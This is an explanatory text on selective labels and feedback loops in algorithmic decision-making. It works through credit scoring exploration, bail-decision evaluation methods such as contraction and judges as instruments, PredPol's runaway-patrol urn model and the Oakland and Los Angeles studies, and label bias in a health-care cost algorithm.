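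Jiang and colleagues also tested the rule on ten public datasets by hiding the labels of rejected cases. It had the lowest loss in 33 of the 40 comparisons in the main paper. On 1,000 German credit records, with a logistic model and a cutoff that half the applicants would pass, the greedy learner's total loss was 35.7. Accepting a random, shrinking share of applicants reduced the loss only to 33.6, while the uncertainty bonus reduced it to 20.3. The bonus did not help the same kind of model on a bank marketing dataset. The researchers chose the best amount of exploration for each method after seeing the results, which a lender cannot do. They also cite work by D. Sculley on spam filtering in which the greedy strategy did better than the original random method for apple tasting.

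Unlike a lottery, targeted exploration selects applicants by their features, so the resulting loans are again an unrepresentative sample. If the lender instead accepts applicants at random and records each one's probability of acceptance, it can weight each outcome correctly and measure how any future scorecard would perform. A lender could use both, favoring uncertain applicants to improve the model and running a small lottery to test it. The studies above do not show how much this combination would earn, because Jiang and colleagues replayed old datasets and Kozodoi and colleagues did not train on the random loans.

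## Bail decisions, where outcomes are seen only for people released

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. A released defendant may miss a court date or commit a new crime. A jailed defendant has no chance to do either, so nobody finds out whether jail was necessary. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this kind of data in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Medical statisticians had already encountered a similar problem, which Schubert and colleagues trace to a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes on verification bias. Verification bias is the error in a test's measured accuracy when only selected patients receive a definitive examination.

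Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether a model would decide better than the judges. They could check the model's decision to jail somebody whom a judge had released, because the court's records show how that person behaved, but they had no outcome to check when the model would release somebody whom a judge had jailed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty when he consulted for a microlender. He could easily check an automated system where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more generous.

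### What judges see and the file leaves out

The automated lender in the previous section recorded every reason for its rejections. A judge also sees the defendant in person, and may react to things that are never recorded.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, with the same age, charge and criminal record. In court, 700 of them are calm and 300 are hostile, but nobody writes this down. If released, 10% of the calm defendants and 50% of the hostile ones would miss their court date. The judges release 90% of the calm defendants and 20% of the hostile ones.

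| | Calm | Hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Released | 630 | 60 | 690 |
| Released and missed court | 63 | 30 | 93 |
| Jailed | 70 | 240 | 310 |
| Jailed, but would have missed court if released | 7 | 120 | 127 |

An analyst with the database sees only the first four figures in the last column. Of the 690 defendants released, 93 (13.5%) missed court, while 127 (41%) of the 310 jailed would have missed it. A model trained on the released defendants gives a 13.5% risk for everybody with this file. It would predict about 42 missed court dates if the court released the 310 jailed defendants, instead of the true 127. The judges would appear to have jailed 310 people who were no riskier than those they released.

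Reweighting on recorded features leaves the estimate at 13.5%, because every file is the same and every released defendant therefore gets the same weight, about 1.45. More elaborate corrections have the same limit if they rely on the file alone. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines reweighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. This "doubly robust" design needs only one of its two parts to be right, but it assumes that recorded features account for who was selected. Here the estimate would still be 13.5% even if both parts fit the files perfectly.

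The judges could also be wrong about hostility. If every defendant, calm or hostile, had a 13.5% chance of missing court, the judges would be jailing hostile people for no good reason, and the released defendants would give a fair estimate of how often the jailed ones would have missed court. The database would look the same, with 690 people released and about 93 missed court dates. More records like these would not show whether the judges had insight or a prejudice.

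### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues noticed that courts also record which judge heard each case. If courts assign judges at random, every judge receives a similar mix of defendants, including a similar share of hostile ones. Many of the people a strict judge jails are therefore similar to people a lenient judge released. The researchers' method, contraction, relies on this similarity.

1. Take the most lenient judge. Suppose she releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them miss court.
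2. Use the model to rank those 900 people by predicted risk.
3. Pick a stricter judge to compare with, who releases, say, 800 of 1,000. Move the 100 riskiest people on the model's list from "released" to "jailed", so that 800 remain free.
4. Count how many of those 800 missed court and divide by all 1,000 cases.
5. Compare the result with the stricter judge's own failure rate, calculated in the same way.

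| Who decides | Released | Missed court | Share of all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 | 18.0% |
| Stricter judge | 800 | 135 | 13.5% |
| Lenient judge, then the model | 800 | 125 | 12.5% |

In this example, 55 of the 100 people whom the model moved to jail had missed court, compared with about 20 if they had been chosen at random. The calculation requires no guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released, because it only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known. Matching the release rates is also important, because a judge who jails more people will have fewer failures however badly she chooses, and a judge who releases many people on principle may still be good at predicting risk.

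Contraction requires that cases be assigned to judges effectively at random, at least among cases heard in the same court at about the same time. It also requires judges who differ in leniency, including a lenient one who has heard many cases. With 1,000 cases per judge, a one-point difference like the one in the table has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a real comparison needs far more cases. The method cannot test a release rate higher than the most lenient judge's, so it cannot show what would happen if the court jailed almost nobody.

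Another limit is that the last row of the table measures the judge and the model together, because the lenient judge has already jailed 100 people, perhaps based on how they behaved in court. A model deciding alone might release 40 of those 100 and jail 40 more of the others to keep the total released at 800. If 15 of the extra 40 jailed had missed court, 110 recorded failures would remain, and the 40 people newly released could add anywhere from 0 to 40 more. The model's failure rate would then be between 11% and 15%. The stricter judge's rate of 13.5% falls inside that range, so the model could be better or worse than that judge. The more often the model would release people whom the lenient judge jailed, the less useful contraction is for evaluating the model alone.

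The approach can also use differences in release rates that don't come from judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) mentions a later study of immigration detention by Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi, which used the near-random assignment of detainees to prisons with different release rates.

### The New York City study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known application. It used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases called for a release decision. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the released defendants to predict risk from the file, and used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to compare the model with human decisions.

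One simulation ranked defendants by predicted risk and jailed the riskiest. This reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. For a court that jails 250 of every 1,000 defendants, a 41.9% reduction would mean jailing about 145.

These figures require more assumptions than contraction does. A court that keeps its jailing rate fixed but chooses different people must release some whom the judges jailed, and nobody observed what those people would have done. The simulation fills in their outcomes from released defendants with similar files, a step that fails in the example of the hostile defendants. Contraction avoids that step but supports a narrower conclusion. Chen and colleagues say the comparisons show that algorithms can outperform *some* judges.

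Kleinberg and colleagues themselves raised another objection, that judges may care about something other than the outcome the model predicts. A judge who cares mostly about violent crime could look like a poor forecaster of missed court dates and still be doing her job well. She might also jail fewer people from a minority that the police arrest more often, and accept a higher failure rate as a result. The researchers checked both possibilities. In their simulations, all categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and a court could achieve the gains while reducing racial disparities. But they could test only aims that the data could measure. If a judge releases a mother because her children would otherwise go into care, a comparison of failure rates includes the risk of releasing her but not the benefit to her children.

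In the main New York analysis, "crime" means failure to appear in court, because state law directed judges to consider only that risk. The 24.7% is therefore a fall in missed court dates, not in robberies and assaults. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) likewise describes the city's judges as deciding on the basis of whether a defendant would fail to appear. A defendant who misses a court date may have fled or may have forgotten the appointment.

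The economist Ashesh Rambachan asked whether any of a broad range of aims, combined with accurate use of the file and of private information, could explain each judge's pattern of releases. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that none could for at least 20% of New York judges. This result is harder to explain away than a gap in failure rates, but it is also more modest, since it leaves open whether most of the judges make systematic mistakes.

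In Yale Scientific, Julia Dressel, who has studied risk-assessment software, argues that courts should not use a risk score to take away the liberty of people who have not yet had a fair trial. Better evaluation of the scores cannot answer this objection. New York's bail reform of January 2020 moved in the direction she favors by releasing people arrested for nonviolent crimes regardless of their predicted risk. Such a law also changes the data, because courts start to see outcomes for the sort of defendant whom judges used to jail.

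The research also led to a working tool, an algorithm that the University of Chicago Crime Lab built for New York City. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two of the study's five authors, acknowledge support for the algorithm from the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency.

### Defendants whom nearly every judge jails

When even lenient judges jail a certain kind of defendant, neither contraction nor reweighting works for that group, because few or no such defendants are released. Reweighting fails even if the file contains everything the judges saw.

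Suppose judges jail everybody who has threatened a witness except a few who are too ill to leave hospital, and those few commit no crimes. If the file does not mention the illness, a model trained on released defendants will learn that people who threaten witnesses are safe to release.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from cases where judges agree. The analyst finds the kinds of defendant whom judges almost always jail, and adds those cases to the training data, labeled as if each person had been released and reoffended. Other jailed defendants stay unlabeled, so where judges disagree, the model learns only from the real outcomes of people who were released.

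Chen and colleagues assume that consistent rejection implies a bad outcome. A less careful version of this assumption failed on data from the lender Monedo, where labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter made the scorecard much worse. Agreement among experts is better evidence than a single rejection, but experts can agree for other reasons. If judges share a prejudice, the method puts it into the training data, and the model learns it as if it were a fact about defendants.

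For that reason the paper offers a second use, as a test in which the analyst trains a model on released defendants only, then checks its predictions for those whom judges consistently jail. If the model rates many of them as low-risk, either it lacks information the judges have or the judges share a mistake. The developer cannot tell which from the data, but at least learns of the conflict before a court uses the model.

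When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient after a cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether that patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this by asking experts directly instead of inferring their opinions from past decisions. Where a patient's outcome is certain, it scores a model's prediction in the ordinary way. Otherwise, it compares the prediction with experts' guesses about what would have happened. These guesses are imperfect and may repeat the beliefs that led doctors to withdraw treatment, but without them the evaluation would leave out the patients whose prognosis is hardest to judge.

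### Judges as an instrument

The chance variation that contraction exploits is an example of what economists call an instrumental variable, or instrument, something that changes a decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of a judge as an instrument and set out three conditions. Judges must differ in how readily they release defendants with the same file. The assignment must be unrelated to defendants' unrecorded features and to their true outcomes. And the judge must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to release or jail.

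Let $O$ be 1 for a released defendant, $y$ be 1 for somebody who would miss court if released, and $Z$ be the judge. Under one further assumption, the true failure rate among everybody with file $x$ is

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(O\,y,\;Z\mid x)}{\operatorname{Cov}(O,\;Z\mid x)}.$$

With two judges, this is the difference between their failure rates across all cases, divided by the difference between their release rates. If all the defendants in the contraction example had the same file, the formula would give

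$$\frac{0.180-0.135}{0.90-0.80}=45\%.$$

That cannot be right. The lenient judge released 900 of her 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them missed court. Even if all 100 people she jailed would have missed court too, the rate would be only 28%. The formula in effect measures the risk of the extra people the lenient judge released and applies it to everybody.

The further assumption rules out this situation by requiring that, among defendants with the same file, the judge's influence on a person's chance of release is uncorrelated with that person's risk. But in practice, lenient and strict judges will tend to agree about the safest defendants and disagree about riskier ones. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only when the assumption holds, and they consider the assumption too strong for most uses.

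Without it, the instrument still gives limits. Between 18% and 28% of defendants would miss court, because the lenient judge's records show that 18% missed it and 72% appeared. The stricter judge's records alone give a wider range, from 13.5% to 33.5%. In general, the lower limit is the largest share of defendants that any judge observed missing court, and the upper limit is 100% minus the largest share that any judge observed appearing. The two limits can come from different judges.

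Chen and colleagues use these limits to train a classifier as well as to evaluate one. If the classifier must predict either "will appear" or "will miss court" and both errors count equally, a range of 18% to 28% for the chance of missing court is precise enough, because "will appear" is the better prediction whenever that chance is below 50%. When the range includes 50%, their procedure assumes the least favourable value during training, much like the pessimistic training for lenders.

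Many other studies that use judges as instruments also assume monotonicity, meaning that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. A judge who is lenient about drugs but strict about violence breaks this assumption. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* calls monotonicity a strong restriction and instead estimates average risk by extrapolating to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. In the example above, 16.9% of released defendants miss court when a judge releases 80%, and 20% do when a judge releases 90%. A straight line through those two points reaches about 23% at full release, within the limits of 18% and 28%. The method replaces an assumption about how individual judges choose with one about how the line continues beyond the most lenient real judge.

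*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the frontier of accuracy and fairness, meaning the best combinations of the two that any algorithm could achieve with given data. An analyst can estimate this frontier exactly if recorded features explain who was released and every kind of defendant had a real chance of release. If judges used unrecorded information, the paper gives only a range for the frontier, and only for certain error measures.

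### Trials of judges with and without advice

The methods described so far use past records. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues published a way to analyse a randomised trial in which judges see an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. The judge makes the final decision in every case, so a court can run the trial without letting the algorithm decide who is released. D'Amour's article explains what such a trial can establish.

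Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, judges without advice release 800 people, of whom 135 miss court, and judges with advice release 820, of whom 130 miss court. Then 665 people appear in the first group and 690 in the second. Because chance decided which cases got advice, about the same number of people in each group would have appeared if released. So the 25 extra appearances mean that judges with advice jailed about 25 fewer people who would have appeared. We can estimate this difference from the trial even though nobody can tell which jailed defendants would have appeared.

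If one needless jailing costs $\ell$ times as much as one missed court date, the change in total cost per case is

$$(1+\ell)\,\Delta f-\ell\,\Delta r,$$

where $\Delta f$ is the change in the share of all defendants who are released and miss court, and $\Delta r$ is the change in the release rate. With $\ell=1$, the example gives $2\times(-0.005)-0.02=-0.03$, or 30 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases. This holds whatever unrecorded factors the judges used. It does require that a defendant's behaviour depends only on the decision in their own case, and not on whether an algorithm had a part in it.

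D'Amour points out that $f$ and $r$ are the same two quantities that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed to compare. The formula adds an explicit weight for each kind of error, which matters because a missed court date harms the public and the courts, while a needless jailing harms the defendant.

The trial cannot give an exact result for an algorithm that decides alone, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed. But using both groups of judges gives narrower limits than using one. Suppose the algorithm would release 850 of every 1,000 defendants. Judges without advice released 760 of these, of whom 120 missed court and 640 appeared. Judges with advice released 780, of whom 110 missed court and 670 appeared. This leaves 90 of the 850 unresolved in the first group and 70 in the second. Combining the groups shows that at least 120 would miss court and at least 670 would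 appear, which leaves only 60 unresolved. D'Amour notes that these limits are tighter than the ones Lakkaraju and colleagues obtained by comparing an algorithm with only the most lenient decision-maker.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score's recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and the score alone would have done worse than the judge. The score adds up points for a few facts such as age and past missed court dates, so the New York model might still have done better. None of the studies described here tested that model in a comparable trial, and its estimated gains depend partly on outcomes that no court observed.

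## Predictive policing and crime recorded only where officers go

A judge's decision determines what the court learns about one defendant, but a police department's choice of where to patrol affects what it learns about whole neighbourhoods. Officers record the offences they see, and they see more where they spend more time.

In the 2010s, many American police departments used predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime is likely and recommends patrols there. If the software learns from the crime those patrols find, its forecasts partly determine its training data.

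PredPol, which the news outlet The Markup (2021) described as reportedly the most widely used of these programs, came out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles. It divides a city into squares 500 feet on a side, forecasts a crime rate for each, and marks the highest-ranked squares for officers to visit between calls. Its designers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the forecast for area $r$ at time $t$ as

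$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate. Each past incident, at time $t_i$, raises the forecast by an amount that depends on $\theta$ and $\omega$, and this increase then fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The formula has no term for the time officers spent in the area, so an area with more crime can get the same forecast as one with more officers to record it.

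Ensign and colleagues distinguish discovered incidents, which officers see while patrolling where the software sent them, from reported incidents, which residents call in. A burglary victim will often phone the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby. Drug possession seldom has a victim to report it, so its records depend much more on where officers look.

### Two areas and an urn

To study discovered incidents alone, Ensign and colleagues imagine one officer who covers two areas, A and B. The aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its share of crime. An urn holds one ball for each past record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets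 the next patrol. The model assumes that the officer has no prejudice and finds crime at each area's true rate.

Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B's correct share is $11/21$, or 52.4%. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, new records arrive in that ratio at first. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it also gets 52.4% of the patrols, and its share of new records becomes

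$$\frac{0.524\times 11}{0.524\times 11+0.476\times 10}\approx 54.8\%.$$

The share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100% with probability 1, however small the difference between the areas.

This happens because the urn counts discoveries without dividing them by the number of patrols, so B's count rises both because its crime rate is higher and because it gets more patrols. In the hot stove effect, by contrast, the learner's estimate of an option is too low because the learner has stopped trying it.

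However, the drift can be very slow. On the average path, B's count grows like A's count raised to the power 1.1. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, B's share reaches 60% only after A's count has grown about 58-fold, which takes roughly 13,400 patrols. Over that time in a real city, luck and old records could matter more than a one-percentage-point difference in crime.

Luck and old records matter most when the two rates are exactly equal. A's share of patrols then doesn't drift steadily towards either area, but nothing pulls it back to 50% either, so patrolling never shows that the areas have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share settles at a random value from the distribution $\text{Beta}(n_A,n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance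 that one area ends up with at least three-quarters of the patrols. With 60 old records for A and 40 for B, A's final share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about five points.

### Discarding records to offset the patrols

If an officer patrols area A nine days in ten and area B on the rest, about nine in ten of the crimes she discovers will be in A, even when both areas have equal crime. Ensign and colleagues model this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. The officer draws a ball to decide where to patrol, and each crime she discovers there adds a ball of that area's colour. To correct the bias, they have her draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new ball only if the second one is the other area's colour.

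When 90% of the balls are red, a discovery in A therefore enters the urn with probability 10%, and a discovery in B with probability 90%. The expected numbers of new balls per day are

$$\text{A: } 0.9\times\lambda_A\times 0.1=0.09\,\lambda_A,\qquad \text{B: } 0.1\times\lambda_B\times 0.9=0.09\,\lambda_B.$$

The frequency of visits cancels out. For any share $p$ of red balls, both areas' crime rates are multiplied by the same factor, $p(1-p)$, so new records are in proportion to the true crime rates. With rates of 10% and 11%, B's share moves towards 52.4% wherever it starts.

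In the 90% case with equal crime rates, the correction makes the officer discard 82% of her discoveries. Ensign and colleagues note that a department could instead keep every record and weight each one according to the chance of a patrol.

Like reweighting for lenders, both versions need every area to have some chance of a patrol. The urn guarantees this by drawing areas at random, but PredPol chose squares by predicted risk. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) describes a large American jurisdiction where PredPol marked the 24 highest-risk squares in each district for every shift, and squares below that cutoff got no recommended patrol.

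Officers still pass through other squares, so a department could in principle estimate how often they visit, but the records may not be good enough. In 2019, the Los Angeles Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies* compared two systems that logged officers' time in PredPol squares. For one police area, the annual totals were 3,877 hours and 901 hours.

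### What calls from residents can and cannot repair

Reported incidents add balls of both colours every day, wherever the officer went. To include them, Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight $w_d$ and reported ones a weight $w_r$, with $w_d+w_r=1$. Let $d$ and $r$ be the rates of discovered and reported incidents in each area, and let $\lambda^*$ be A's true share of crime. If both kinds of record follow the true crime rates and B has more crime, A's share of the balls settles at

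$$x^*=\frac{1+\kappa}{2}-\sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2-\kappa\lambda^*},\qquad \kappa=\frac{w_r(r_A+r_B)}{w_d(d_B-d_A)}.$$

The table applies the formula with equal weights.

| Crime rates in A and B | B's true share | B's long-run share, discoveries only | B's long-run share, discoveries and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% |
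| 10% and 30% | 75.0% | 100% | 82.3% |

Calls from residents prevent the runaway result, and they remove almost all of the error when areas have similar crime rates. A substantial error remains when the rates differ, which is when a department has most reason to want a forecast. Ensign and colleagues remove it by filtering the incidents that officers discover and leaving those that residents report unfiltered.

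Neither the reports nor the filter can correct for differences in how often people call the police. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but A's residents report 60% of it and B's only 40%. The urn settles at 60:40. Patrols find the same amount of crime per visit in both areas, but A gets 60% of the visits and therefore 60% of the discoveries. Filtering the discoveries would reduce the imbalance but not remove it.

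The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites federal figures showing that victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022. An earlier federal report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than white and higher-income victims. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections may fail if the records do not follow true crime rates.

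### The Oakland simulation

Comparing police records with actual crime requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, built one for drug offences in Oakland, California. They created a simulated population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs.

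Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

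The simulated patrols in this first run did not change the records, so the disparity came from data the police already had rather than from feedback. In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra officers would record 20% more crime in each targeted square, and they fed the added incidents back into the algorithm. The gap between its forecasts for targeted and other squares grew wider than in the first run.

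Ensign and colleagues tested their urn on the same data, using the area with the most drug records, 609, and a randomly chosen area with seven. The first area had 87 times as many records but only 1.6 times as many estimated drug incidents per day (3.69 against 2.36), so it should have received 61% of the patrols. When the urn used discovered incidents alone, and each old record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the first area's share eventually reached 100%. With the filter, it settled near 61%. They also simulated a year of PredPol's algorithm 300 times. The unfiltered forecasts varied greatly from run to run, while the filtered ones stayed around the correct share but were still noisy.

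One objection is that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors. She added that the feedback result holds wherever people use drugs.

A more serious limitation is that the simulation does not measure any deployed system, because no police department was using the software this way. Oakland had set aside money for PredPol but had not bought it, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), and PredPol did not forecast drug crime. The simulation shows what the algorithm would do with records that depend heavily on where police look.

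### The company's reply and a trial in Los Angeles

In Mic's article *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the company left out drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. It used reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft instead. This is a good answer to the urn's worst case, in which every record comes from a patrol, but it does not deal with differences in reporting. HRDAG replied that residents' calls also give an uneven picture of crime.

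Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom co-founded PredPol, argue in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that a feedback loop in reported crime would send officers towards places where residents ask for help. Their evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. The trial randomised each day whether officers received a map of 20 squares chosen by the algorithm or by a human analyst.

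The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts'. Arrests inside the marked squares roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but reported crime there was also higher. Arrests per reported crime did not differ significantly in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. Crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

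The trial is fair evidence that the software did not make arrests more racially skewed than analysts' maps did. It is weaker evidence about whether either kind of map matched where crime happened. It was also poorly suited to detecting a runaway loop, which builds up over months in the department's records. Each division switched at random between days using the algorithm's maps and days using the analysts', and both kinds of day added to the same records, so any gradual distortion would have affected both.

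### Patrols that prevent crime, and patrols that never happened

The urn model leaves out deterrence. If a patrol car discourages a burglar, there is no burglary to report, and the area looks safer than it would without the patrol. Jabri measured this effect using a change in November 2019, when the jurisdiction she studied added burglary to the crimes PredPol forecast. The software kept generating the old list of squares in the background but stopped sending it to officers. She could therefore compare squares officers had been told to visit with similar squares they were never shown.

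Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 marked squares, and there was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. When recorded burglaries fall, an area's forecast falls and officers go elsewhere, which limits the feedback loop. Extra traffic incidents would raise the forecast if the software included them. Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests even without a runaway loop, partly because arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell.

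A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the recommendations, and many did not. The Los Angeles inspector general counted 24,247 visits to PredPol squares in January 2019, and about 74% of them lasted less than a minute. The two squares where officers spent the most time contained police buildings. The inspector general could not determine whether the program reduced crime, and the department announced changes to it later that year, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data to predict where crimes will* (2019).

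A 2021 investigation by The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American jurisdictions. The software marked neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents most often, which matched existing patterns of arrest. But in the 11 jurisdictions that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the marked areas were the same on days with and without a forecast. The forecasts may have reflected earlier policing without much effect on what officers did next.

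Plainfield, New Jersey, is an extreme case. In 2018, officers visited 129 of the 23,760 locations the software marked, and officials told The Markup that even those visits were coincidences. Of the 23,631 forecasts for places officers did not visit, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type. A high success rate was unlikely because the software made about 80 forecasts a day, while the city's busiest day had 22 reported crimes. A police captain said the department dropped the software because officers hardly used it.

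PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-planning product, but said it had bought none of the crime-prediction code. The studies above all concern PredPol, so they do not show how its successors behave. In 2023, SoundThinking advertised that its product could use elements of risk terrain modelling, which looks for features of a place, such as vacant lots, that are associated with crime. That method also learns from crime data, so it can have the same gaps if the data come from police records.

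## Health-care costs used as a label for illness

Police records omit crimes that nobody sees or reports. American health insurers have a more complete record of their spending, because doctors and hospitals bill them for each patient's care. A model that predicts this spending can therefore learn from an accurate label for every patient. But a hospital that uses the predictions to find its sickest patients is treating spending as a measure of illness, and the gap between spending and illness is called label bias.

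### A score for choosing who gets extra care

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs help from dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the largest of these products. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

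The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. In the health system the researchers studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

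The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients who received primary care between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that threshold. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold to 46.5%.

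The 46.5% figure measures the size of the disparity. No real model could be expected to reach it, because the simulation used patients' actual illness in the year the score was supposed to predict, which nobody knows at enrolment. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of the patients it ranked highest were Black.

### How unequal access enters the label

Suppose full treatment costs \$2,000 a year for each chronic condition. Two patients have five conditions each. The first gets all the care she needs and costs her insurer \$10,000. The second lives far from a clinic and cannot easily take time off work, so she gets only 70% of the care she needs and costs \$7,000. A third patient has four conditions, gets full treatment and costs \$8,000. A ranking by cost puts him above the second patient, although he is healthier.

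If $y$ is the number of conditions, $s$ the share of needed care that the patient receives and $k$ the cost of fully treating one condition, the recorded label is

$$\tilde y = k\,s\,y+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable variation with an average of zero. With enough data, a flexible model approaches $k\,\mathbb E[s\,y\mid x]$. Any feature that carries information about access therefore changes the prediction, even if it carries none about illness.

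More data makes the wrong ranking more likely. Suppose costs vary around the averages above with a standard deviation of \$10,000, and the model estimates the cost of each type of patient from $n$ earlier patients of that type. The chance that it ranks the patient with four conditions above the second patient, who has five, is about $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 69% with 50 earlier patients of each type, 84% with 200 and 98% with 800. If the labels differed from illness only by random errors, more data would instead bring the model closer to the right ranking.

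Obermeyer and colleagues found a gap of this kind in the real data. Care for Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and \$1,144 less than for white patients with the same specific illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that transport, work and child care make it harder for poorer patients to get treatment, and that distrust and doctors' behaviour also matter. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

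Leaving race out of the model did not prevent the bias, because other features can carry much of the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested this by adding increasing amounts of label bias to several datasets. Unfairness grew fastest in datasets where the other features strongly predicted a person's group. In two datasets where those features predicted group weakly, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference.

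According to *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026), a new model of Medicare spending placed 15.8% of Black beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% under the older model. The true figure was 16.0%, so the new model was more accurate. Spending is the right target for risk adjustment, which sets payments according to expected costs. But if a hospital used these predictions to allocate care, the greater accuracy would make it less likely to select people who spend little because they have trouble getting treatment.

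### Why the accuracy tests found nothing wrong

The commercial algorithm treated Black and white patients almost equally when judged by cost. Later health-care costs were \$5,147 for Black patients and \$4,995 for white patients at the median score, and \$35,541 and \$34,059 in the top 5% of scores. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by cost prediction when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, so its evaluation would also miss differences in illness that costs did not reflect.

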